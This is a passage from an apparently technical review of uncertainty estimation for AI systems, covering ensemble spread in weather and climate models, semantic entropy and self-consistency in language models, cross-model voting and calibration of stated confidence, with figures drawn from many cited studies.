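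A good ratio also holds only for the quantity tested. The West African ensemble's ratio fell from 0.92 at single grid points to 0.76 for averages over boxes two degrees wide, so the grid-point ratio would mislead a flood forecaster who needs the total rain over a river basin. Almeida and colleagues got ratios of 0.84 to 0.93 for temperature at weather stations, lower than on their global grid. McGibbon and colleagues got a nearly perfect ratio for weather, but when they ran the model over decades, the observed annual global temperature was above every ensemble member far too often. They conclude that users cannot yet interpret the spread as climate uncertainty.

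### When conditions change

A network learns how widely to spread its predictions from past errors, so what it learns may not hold in a changed climate. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, tested this on El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They used climate simulations running from 1850 to 2098, so they could check predictions about the future. They trained one ensemble of 100 networks on simulated data up to 1949, a second on data up to 2024 and a third on the whole period. They used a proper score to train each network to give probabilities for four phases, from La Niña (the cool phase) to El Niño, up to 24 months ahead.

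Predictions got worse during the simulated 21st century, and from about 2040 the networks also disagreed more. Both effects were larger in the two ensembles that had not been trained on data from the future. Each network's own uncertainty estimate was a much less reliable sign of falling accuracy. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, it fell slightly as accuracy declined. A deployer who expects conditions to change should therefore track disagreement separately, even if it is a small part of the total uncertainty.

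But disagreement equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging the networks, as McAfee and Barnes show, so it doesn't estimate the error that remains. Suppose two networks give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, so the ensemble says 0.7. If the event happens, the networks' penalties average 0.13 and the ensemble's is 0.09. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.53 and 0.49. The improvement is 0.04 both times, which is the variance of 0.9 and 0.5, but the ensemble's penalty is more than five times as large when the event doesn't happen. In the El Niño tests, disagreement rose by similar amounts in all four phases, but accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña.

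Under familiar conditions, these ensembles were slightly underconfident and had higher calibration error than any of their members. Averaging makes predictions more accurate, but the ensemble's highest probability can never exceed the average of its members' highest probabilities. If the members are already calibrated, the ensemble's accuracy therefore exceeds its confidence. Older research, including a 2019 benchmark by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, had led to a consensus that ensembles improve calibration, which is to be expected when the single networks are overconfident, as they often are. McAfee and Barnes corrected the underconfidence with temperature scaling.

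Disagreement between different AI models has similar strengths and weaknesses. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI climate models with five physics-based ones. The variance between models in monthly land temperature was 0.73 K² for the AI models and 2.18 K² for the physics-based ones. The AI models had all learned to imitate ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, which the paper suggests is why they agree so closely about the seasons. Compared with ERA5, the AI group's range of climates was modestly too narrow, and the physics-based group's was too wide by a larger margin. This test pools all the months, so it doesn't show whether the spread was right for any particular month.

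When the researchers warmed the simulated oceans by 2 degrees, the variance between AI models roughly doubled to 1.42 K², though the uncertainty was wide. Some of the models' responses were physically implausible, so the extra disagreement was a useful warning. The team left two diffusion models out of the main comparison partly because their temperatures varied far too little. The variance between their runs was 0.91 K², compared with 2.37 K² for the other AI models.

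### When the networks agree too much

Disagreement within an ensemble can warn of errors only if the networks differ enough. Vieira and colleagues tested graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points in data such as molecules or road maps. On one benchmark, the networks estimated missing traffic speeds on a road network and gave a variance for each. An ensemble of five had a typical error of 13.6, compared with 16.4 for a baseline that predicted the same distribution everywhere. But the ensemble's negative log-likelihood, a proper score for which lower is better, was 2.39, far worse than the baseline's 1.37. A single network scored 2.51. Each network was overconfident, and the five agreed too closely for combining them to correct this.

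This was the worst of the eight datasets, and on the others the ensembles usually beat the baseline. But the gains over a single network were small. In classification, the ensemble assigned less than 1% more probability to the right answers, compared with about 20% in classic computer-vision tests. For numerical predictions the gain was typically 5%, and it came mostly from more accurate averages rather than better uncertainty estimates. Ten networks did no better than five, and the gains were just as small on unfamiliar data. Vieira and colleagues attribute the similarity to the way these networks smooth information across neighbouring points, so the result may not apply to other designs. *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions* (2025) reports that diversity can also collapse during training, which is a reason to measure it on the finished networks.

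For large language models, the collapse is less bleak than it sounds, because the avoidable error that an ensemble misses shrinks faster than the part it reveals as models grow. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured how much pooling several models improves their predictions of the next piece of text. This improvement is the visible part of the models' avoidable error, and the avoidable error that remains after pooling is the invisible part. In the Pythia family of models, the fitted trends imply that making the models ten times larger cuts the visible part by about 37% and the invisible part by about 48%.

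Larger models disagree less with each other, but their disagreement accounts for a larger share of their error. The exact share is uncertain because nobody knows how much of the error is unavoidable. A second method, which compares the models with a reference model, gave similar trends. Disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, which is useful for deferral.

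These results come mostly from models trained separately, and few deployers can afford to train several. A cheaper method is to copy a partly trained model and continue training each copy on the same data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the copies disagree less the later they split, because each one inherits the errors learned before that point. The researchers expect the same weakness in ensembles that add small sets of trainable weights to one finished model (LoRA). The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists as an open question whether anyone can restore the diversity of large models without the cost of full ensembles.

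## Applying the checks to repeated samples from a language model

A deployer can treat a single language model as an ensemble by asking it the same question several times and using its answers in place of the networks' predictions. If the answers are numbers, their spread has its usual meaning. But most answers are words, which have no standard deviation, so their variation needs a different measure.

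### From ten answers to one number

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia, with random sampling switched on. Seven answers give Canberra, two give Sydney and one gives Melbourne. A second language model typically groups the answers by meaning, comparing them in pairs and putting two in the same group if each implies the other.

Sample agreement, the share of the largest group, is 0.7. Semantic entropy takes all the groups into account. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

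semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30. Entropy also depends on how scattered the minority answers are. Groups of 7 and 3 would give 0.61, and groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 would give 0.94, although agreement is 0.7 in both cases.

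Mistakes in grouping affect both measures. If the program wrongly splits the seven Canberra answers into groups of 4 and 3, agreement drops to 0.4 and entropy rises to 1.28. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of semantic entropy that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting every answer equally. This requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

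Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Kuhn and Gal made it widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In that paper, they aimed to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning a different random seed could produce a different answer. They explicitly excluded errors that a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception learned from its training data. Semantic entropy is therefore not a general error detector, although deployers can easily mistake it for one.

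### What the variation measures

Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer at one sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. For a one-word answer, the software raises the model's probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. If the model gives Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 at a temperature of 1, Canberra's share rises to 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.60 at a temperature of 2. At temperatures near zero, every answer is Canberra. Changing the temperature changes agreement without adding any information about Australia, so a threshold that works at one temperature may fail at another.

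Small samples add noise. If a model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time, 92% of batches of ten samples will contain five to nine "Canberra" answers. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model gives an answer, but not of how likely that answer is to be correct.

### Testing agreement as a probability

For each question with a known answer, the tester finds the model's most common answer and treats the share of samples that gave it as the predicted probability that it is right. The tester then plots these predictions against how often the answers were right on a reliability diagram.

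Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family using 265,000 answers, which 53 people collected for a graduate computer science course. They drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The results for GPQA were:

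| Model | Mean agreement | Majority answer right | ECE | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Error rate in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

All the models were badly overconfident, and the largest was the worst. But a deployer could rescale the confidence scores, so how well they rank answers matters more. If a gate accepts only answers with at least 80% agreement, it defers 23% of cases for GPT-4.1 and reduces the error rate only from 52% to 48%. For the mini model with step-by-step reasoning, it defers 41% of cases and reduces the error rate from 42% to 28%. That is a real improvement, but still far from a usable error rate on questions this hard.

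Agreement was positively correlated with correctness for all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation was generally higher on AIME than on GPQA, plausibly because wrong guesses are less likely to coincide among AIME's thousand possible answers than among GPQA's four. A rule that stopped sampling once a consensus emerged used 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate.

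These results don't settle how current models behave. GPT-4.1 is an old model, it wasn't asked to reason, and some GPQA questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct. Ding also tested three newer Claude models from Anthropic, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions and no control over the temperature. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 but 36% of the time for the larger Opus 4.7. The samples are too small to show that larger models are generally worse, but they do show that a deployer can't assume a result from one model holds for another, even within the same family.

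Some of the agreement between samples on multiple-choice questions comes from the model's preference for an option's position, such as C, regardless of its content. Ding shuffled the options for 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in all orders for only 56% of them, and the mini model for only 35%. If a deployer shuffles the options between samples, a preference for a position appears as disagreement about the answer.

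### Wrong answers that repeat

Semantic entropy works moderately well on ordinary factual questions. Ma and colleagues tested it with two models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, on one English and one Chinese dataset, and got ROC areas between 0.70 and 0.77. But when all the samples for a question have the same meaning, the entropy is zero. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones within this group, so the ROC area within this group is 0.50. In some datasets, Ma and colleagues found that nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Because zero is the lowest possible entropy, a gate that accepts any answers has to accept the whole group.

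Misconceptions are the hardest case. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of popular false beliefs. On these questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ROC area of only 0.58 for semantic entropy with Qwen2-7B, and 0.55 to 0.60 across four small, older models. This is what we would expect from the 2024 paper's definition.

A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers don't. Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen2-7B's internal activity and got an area of 0.94 on TruthfulQA. But the classifier needs labelled examples, and they tested it on prewritten answers instead of the model's own. When they trained classifiers only on TruthfulQA and applied them to other question sets, the areas fell to between 0.39 and 0.66.

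Ma and colleagues use a different internal signal, the raw scores that a language model gives every possible next word before it computes probabilities. The conversion to probabilities keeps only the differences between scores, so scores of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as scores of 3 and 1. This loses useful information, because low scores for every word can be a sign of unfamiliar material. Averaging the raw scores raised the area for unanimous answers from 0.50 to between 0.59 and 0.67, which is an improvement but still a weak basis for a gate.

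Wrong answers may agree so strongly because the model has a consistently high probability of giving one particular wrong answer. If it gives that answer 80% of the time, an average of about 80% of independent samples will agree on it, and the majority will nearly always be wrong. Alternatively, the samples in a batch may depend on each other in some way beyond this shared tendency.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement between samples a stable preference can explain. They held out one batch of samples whose majority answer was wrong and used the other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. Then they simulated independent draws with those probabilities, kept the simulated batches whose majority answer was wrong, and divided the average agreement in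 those batches by the agreement in the real ones. A ratio of 1 means a stable preference explains all of the agreement.

| Models | Samples per batch | Ratio on GPQA | Ratio on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 50 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families | 32 | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

The GPT-4.1 figures come from Ding's data, so they aren't independent evidence that agreement misleads. The difference between the two rows could also come from the prompts rather than the models. Ding's students each wrote their own prompts, while Zhang and colleagues used one fixed prompt for the open-weight models. If a model's preference changes with the wording, samples from one prompt will agree with each other more than we would expect from the other batches. Zhang and colleagues found that such changes between batches could more than account for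 the unexplained agreement on AIME.

Drawing a hundred samples instead of ten won't expose this kind of error, but varying the prompt's wording might. In pairs of batches from GPT-4.1 mini on the same GPQA question, the majority answer differed 40% of the time, and 17% of the time when agreement was at least 98%. These data aren't enough to confirm that the wording caused this, but a deployer can easily test whether ten samples from ten versions of a prompt rank errors better than ten from one version.

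This also has a limit, because on 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested it, whatever prompt they had written.

### Different models as the ensemble

A natural next step is to ask several different models. This helps only if their errors differ, for the same reason as with deep ensembles, where disagreement contains nothing of the error that all members share. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, works out the consequence for voting. Suppose n models each have the same probability p of being right, and the correlation between any two models' results is γ. The share of right votes then has a variance of

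p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)γ) / n.

For m independent voters it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ).

With 20 models and a correlation γ of 0.3, the effective number is 20/6.7, or about 3. A thousand models would raise it only to 3.3, because it cannot exceed 1/γ.

The formula describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. For example, a large group of models might answer yes-or-no questions independently, each with an 80% chance of being right on nine questions in ten and a 20% chance on the tenth, which is a trick question. The majority will be right on all the ordinary questions and wrong on all the trick ones, so adding more models won't reduce the 10% error rate. About 80% of the models agree in both cases, so the size of the majority can't be used to identify the wrong answers.

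The correlation in this example is about 0.17. If each model had a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 55% chance on the other half, the correlation would rise to about 0.21, yet a vote among enough models would be right every time. Aksu proves that the error voting can't remove is the share of cases in which a common cause makes each model more likely to be wrong than right. A deployer should therefore look for kinds of questions that most models get wrong, rather than rely on an average correlation.

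Such questions exist. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With three wrong options, some matches would happen by chance, but far fewer than 87%. Ding found the same tendency on a small scale. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, while their general preferences for certain letters would predict about five matches.

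A majority vote of the 15 models got 84.3% of the Colombian questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. That is true for someone who already knows which model is best, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average was about 75%. Some of the hardest questions were flawed or depended on a document the models didn't have, so shared mistakes on those questions are weak evidence of shared misconceptions.

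Models also share errors when they forecast events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But this overstates how similar the models' judgments are, because comparing every model's forecast with the same outcome makes their errors correlate, as it does in a deep ensemble. For example, two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

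### What disagreement between models adds

Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right, though shared errors weaken it. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. A gate that accepted only questions on which all 15 chose the same option would therefore have accepted between 95 and 100 questions, with at most five errors. The error rate on accepted questions would have been 5% or less, compared with 9.5% for the best model on all the questions, but people would have had to answer about two-thirds of the questions themselves.

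Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine both kinds of disagreement. For the model whose answer the system will use, they compute

within-model uncertainty = 1 − average similarity among its own answers,

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of the other models.

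Suppose the model answers Sydney every time, while three of four other models always answer Canberra and the fourth always answers Sydney. If similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the within-model uncertainty is 0 but the total is 0.75. If all four other models always answered Sydney, the total would also be 0 and the error would go undetected.

To keep the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues used ten samples for each measure, either all from one model or two from each of five. They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, and total uncertainty had the higher average ROC area on every task. For larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using total uncertainty raised the area from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

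The gains at a fixed acceptance rate were smaller. When the gate accepted 80% of answers, using total uncertainty cut the error rate from 33.8% to 30.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, but raised it from 25% to 27% on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak TruthfulQA results to the many acceptable ways of answering, which make models appear to disagree when they don't. Misconceptions shared by the models would also weaken the results. The method suits questions with one short right answer, and it did poorly at ranking summaries, where two good summaries may have little in common.

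Comparing answers with other models was most informative when the first model was most consistent. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model uncertainty, disagreement between models was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some systems consult other models only when the first one's answers vary, which saves money but misses the confident errors that repeated sampling can't find.

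Past outcomes can make a group of models even more useful by showing how much weight to give each one. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on prediction market questions and used logistic regression on 160 older questions to weight the models. On 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended, the weighted forecast had a better Brier score than any single model and than simple averages. A deployer who has enough cases with known answers can do the same, and can include disagreement between the models as an input.

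### Answers that vary too little or too much

Researchers often find that a language model's answers vary less than those of the people it is supposed to represent, a problem called mode collapse. Training on human preferences may contribute, because people who rate answers tend to favour typical ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that answers can vary too much as well as too little, and that further training can correct both problems.

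The collision probability measures variety as the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If a model's answers have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If people's answers to the same question had shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, their collision probability would be 0.34. The ratio of the model's value to people's would be about 1.6, which would mean that the model's answers are too uniform. A ratio below 1 means that they vary too much.

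Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough examples all four came close to 1. On programming tasks, where they compared programs by structure, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved both the low and the high ones towards 1. They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution is from the target, so eliminating that divergence must also correct the variety.

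This repair is right when the truth is one more draw from a population, such as the next customer's answer to a survey. The samples can then satisfy the same exchangeability condition as a sound weather ensemble. On factual questions, however, the samples may vary as much as people's answers do without showing how likely the model is to be right. A model that learned to imitate the public's answers to TruthfulQA would repeat popular misconceptions about as often as the public does.

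## Applying the checks to the confidence a model states

A deployer can ask the model how likely a single answer is to be right instead of drawing many answers. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state such probabilities in 2022. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues counted 53 papers on stated confidence since then.

### Ways to ask

Most researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the model answer a multiple-choice question and give the probability, from 0 to 100, that its answer is right. They tell the model that 100 means complete certainty and 25 means a random guess among four options. For numerical questions, the model can instead state a range, such as 10 to 15 million with 90% confidence. It can also hedge in words ("probably", "I think"),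 which the deployer then has to convert into numbers.

A fourth method is to ask for a separate judgement on a finished answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a second request that tells the model to write only the confidence number. In a variant called P(True), the model judges whether the answer is true, and the deployer reads the probability it gives to the word "true". This requires access to the model's probabilities.

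No format for stating confidence is best for every model. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with percentages on SimpleQA. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if unsure, its hedges had a ROC area of 0.82, while its percentages were no better than chance at 0.49. GPT-5's percentages did better than its hedges, at 0.72 against 0.53. Without the instruction to hedge, the area for hedges fell to 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.50 for GPT-5, so a deployer can't rely on the hedges in ordinary answers.

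The scale on which a model states its confidence also matters. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a later version of *Rescaling confidence*, found that the three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's stated confidences. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%. The paper also reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 for this model, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If all the figures came from one pool of answers, the area could not exceed about 0.57, though averaging over three question sets may explain part of the difference.

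For all seven models tested, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 is ideal. A 60–100 scale gave worse results because the models still chose numbers near the top. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, one model gave numbers well outside the range 21% of the time. The 0–20 scale is easy to try, but deployers should test it on their own task before relying on it.

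Rewording the request for confidence changes the result more than rewording the question does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a stability score of 0.913 when the request is reworded and 0.986 when the question is. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions but told them to play different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. Calibration varied drastically between roles, with errors as high as 44%. A deferral threshold is therefore reliable only for the prompt on which the deployer tested it.

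Some evidence suggests that a model should not answer a question and rate its confidence in the same reply. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and looked for directions in their internal activity that correspond to accuracy and stated confidence. When a model only rated its chance of solving a problem, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). When it also solved the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. But the ConfidenceBench prompt also asks for both at once, and the best models on that benchmark are well calibrated, so larger models may not have this problem.

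### Ranges for numerical forecasts

Checking stated ranges is the closest match to the ensemble tests, because interval coverage directly shows whether the ranges are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the year's silver deficit. The models could search news articles from January to August 2025, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026.

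No model reached 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. If the errors were normally distributed, Gemini's ranges would be about 76% as wide as they should be and DeepSeek's about 53%. These ratios are similar to the spread-error ratios of the narrower AI weather ensembles.

Coverage fell as the quantities grew, from above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10 to below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. The selection effect described for the river flows probably explains part of this decline. Grouping questions by the model's own estimate would show how much of the decline remains.

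The models did state wider ranges when their estimates were further off, which suggests that the width is somewhat informative. However, Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value, which can create a correlation by itself. For example, a model that always answers "80 to 120" has a relative width of 0.8 and a relative error of 1 if the truth is 50, but 0.2 and 0.5 if the truth is 200. The relative width and error rise together even though the range never changes. A deployer should divide the width by the midpoint of the range, which is known before the true value is, and then run the discard test.

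The number of searches may itself be a useful signal, which a gate could use before anyone knows the outcome. Coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times, presumably because models searched longer on harder questions.

More reasoning helped some models. In a test with background information but no search, raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high increased coverage from 65% to 73%. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two to three points. GPT-5.1 went from 77% to 78% at medium effort and back to 76% at high effort, which could easily be chance. Naming the confidence level in the prompt helped GPT-5.4 about as much as more reasoning helped Opus 4.5. Its coverage dropped from 75% to 68% when the prompt asked for a range without saying "90%".

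### The perception tunnel

A model that applied confidence levels correctly would give a much wider range at 99% than at 90%. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident* (October 2025) with FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models gave their ranges in powers of ten. For small commercial models, 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. The requested level made almost no difference. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time at 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

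These models are old, and newer ones respond better to the requested level. Qin and Andriushchenko found that three larger models widened their ranges as the requested level rose from 80% to 95%, but not by enough, so the shortfall grew.

To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a full distribution of possible answers but can access only a slice of it on each query, as if through a tunnel, and states a range for that slice as though it were the whole. If the slice always contains 65% of the probability, a 90% range within it contains 0.9 × 65%, or 58.5%, of the full distribution, and a 99% range contains 64%. Coverage would therefore hardly rise with the requested level and could never exceed 65%, which roughly fits the results for GPT-4o mini.

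Asking the same question many times can test the hypothesis, because it assumes that the slice moves at random between queries. With a 65% slice, the lower end of a 90% range would fall anywhere from the 3rd to the 38th percentile of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that the 5th percentile of many such lower ends approaches the 5th percentile of the full distribution, and that the 95th percentile of the upper ends approaches the 95th. The range between these two values should contain the answer 90% of the time if the model's full distribution is sound.

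If the model repeats nearly the same range each time, the combined range will be no wider and the hypothesis fails. A rise in coverage would be weaker evidence for the hypothesis, since any random variation in the answers widens the combined range. A stricter test is whether coverage matches the requested level at all of 90%, 95% and 99%, as it should if the hypothesis is right. Checking the 99% level takes hundreds of queries per question, because it depends on the most extreme half per cent at each end.

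### Confidence in right-or-wrong answers

The results are better for multiple-choice questions. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models on 200 private questions, each asked three times. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid.

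The paper compares each Brier score with 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random and states 25%. That is a poor baseline for a model that is usually right. A better one is the uncertainty term of the Brier score, which is what the model would get by stating its overall accuracy every time, as Signal A did. The improvement on it equals resolution minus reliability:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | Improvement | ECE |
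|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.069 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 | 0.198 |
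| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 | 0.344 |
| One human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 | 0.053 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but Gemini's score depends more on answering correctly and less on stating lower confidence when it is wrong. This agrees with the earlier test in which a stricter threshold reduced Sonnet 4.6's error rate but not Gemini's.

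Some of the improvement comes from recognising the type of question. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 92% of the spatial questions right but 28% of the unknowable ones. Stating the average accuracy for each type would have lowered the volunteer's score from 0.208 to 0.157, about half of the total improvement. A deployer whose cases are all of one type should expect stated confidence to help less than this benchmark suggests.

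Newer models usually do better. The Claude Opus models improved steadily from 4.1 to 4.6, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. Flash-Lite is a small model, and larger models do better than smaller ones within each generation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

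Reasoning helps up to a point. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort. At high effort it was 0.121, which is not a real difference from standard effort given the variation between runs. Tao and colleagues also found that GPT-5's percentages and hedges were both better when it reasoned before answering.

### Why stated confidence is too high

Neglecting the tails of a distribution can't explain overconfidence in right-or-wrong answers, which have no tails. Models may instead be copying how people write about certainty. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in several collections of text and found that 100 is especially common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who say they are completely sure. But the percentages in the text matched the models' own only weakly to moderately, with rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.47. The collections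 were also stand-ins for the models' training data, which companies don't publish.

Training on human preferences probably makes the problem worse. Ulmer and colleagues describe earlier work in which reward models gave negative scores to hedged statements. Reward models learn to predict what human raters will like and then guide the training of a language model, so a language model that hedges less gets higher scores.

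*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After training, the average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22 for confidence taken from the probabilities the models gave to each option, and from 0.39 to 0.61 for stated percentages. The models were already badly overconfident in their stated percentages before this training, so the training can't be the only cause.

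The same study found that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears as their own. Moving the answer from the assistant's message to the user's message lowered stated confidence by 18 percentage points on average and improved calibration. The change is easy to try, but the test overstates its benefit. The models rated all four options of each question, three of which are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every option improves calibration. A deployer needs to know whether the change improves the ranking of the answers the model chooses.

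A model's stated confidence may also depend too little on the answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) mentions this as a proposed cause, and Kim and Kang found evidence for it in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). They gave models either a correct answer or another model's plausible wrong one, and the models stated almost the same confidence in both cases. A model that rates only the question can recognise a hard topic, but it can't detect a mistake on an easy one.

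### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. Developers often reward only right answers, which makes guessing free. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method by Damani and colleagues that also subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, and it is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model gains by being honest about p and gains more by raising it.

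This reward is directly connected to deferral. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it by averaging the reward over hypothetical users, with every possible confidence threshold equally common. A developer who expects only strict thresholds could give those more weight in the average.

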